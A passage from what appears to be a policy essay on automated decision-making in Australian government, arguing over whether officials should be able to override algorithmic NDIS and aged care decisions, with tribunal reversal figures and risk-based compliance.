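Wide powers may bring back the inconsistency that the health department warned of when it defended the aged care algorithm. Officials would also spend time on requests that do not change the decision, and the savings from automation would shrink. UTS (2026), a critic of the NDIS provisions, wrote in a comment on the bill, "Humans aren't always better than machines at making decisions."

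The best reply is that most of this inconsistency already exists at the tribunal. Brennan and her co-authors report that new tribunal cases about NDIS decisions rose by 77% in 2024–25, and that the decision changed in 73% of cases. People who go to a tribunal are not typical, and the figures mostly predate the new automation powers. But if the tribunal is going to change a decision under the correct or preferable standard, it is cheaper for an official to apply that standard first, and fairer to people who cannot manage a tribunal case.

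How much compliance burden is justified also depends on the scheme. In *Automated Decision-Making in Government*, Chaney (2026) argues that compliance requirements should vary with risk. The minimal clause and a duty to answer letters could be enough for a register of doctors' placements, while a scheme that decides whether someone can shower safely at home justifies the strong clause.

This reply answers only part of the objection. Under the strong clause, officials must increase a payment whenever they are satisfied that a higher one is preferable, and in a scheme with a fixed budget, other people may wait longer as a result. Written reasons and published numbers would show how often this happens. If officials replaced 5,000 decisions in a year for the same reason, the agency could change the program's rule, or ask Parliament to change the law, so that everyone in that position got the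 same result without having to write a letter.
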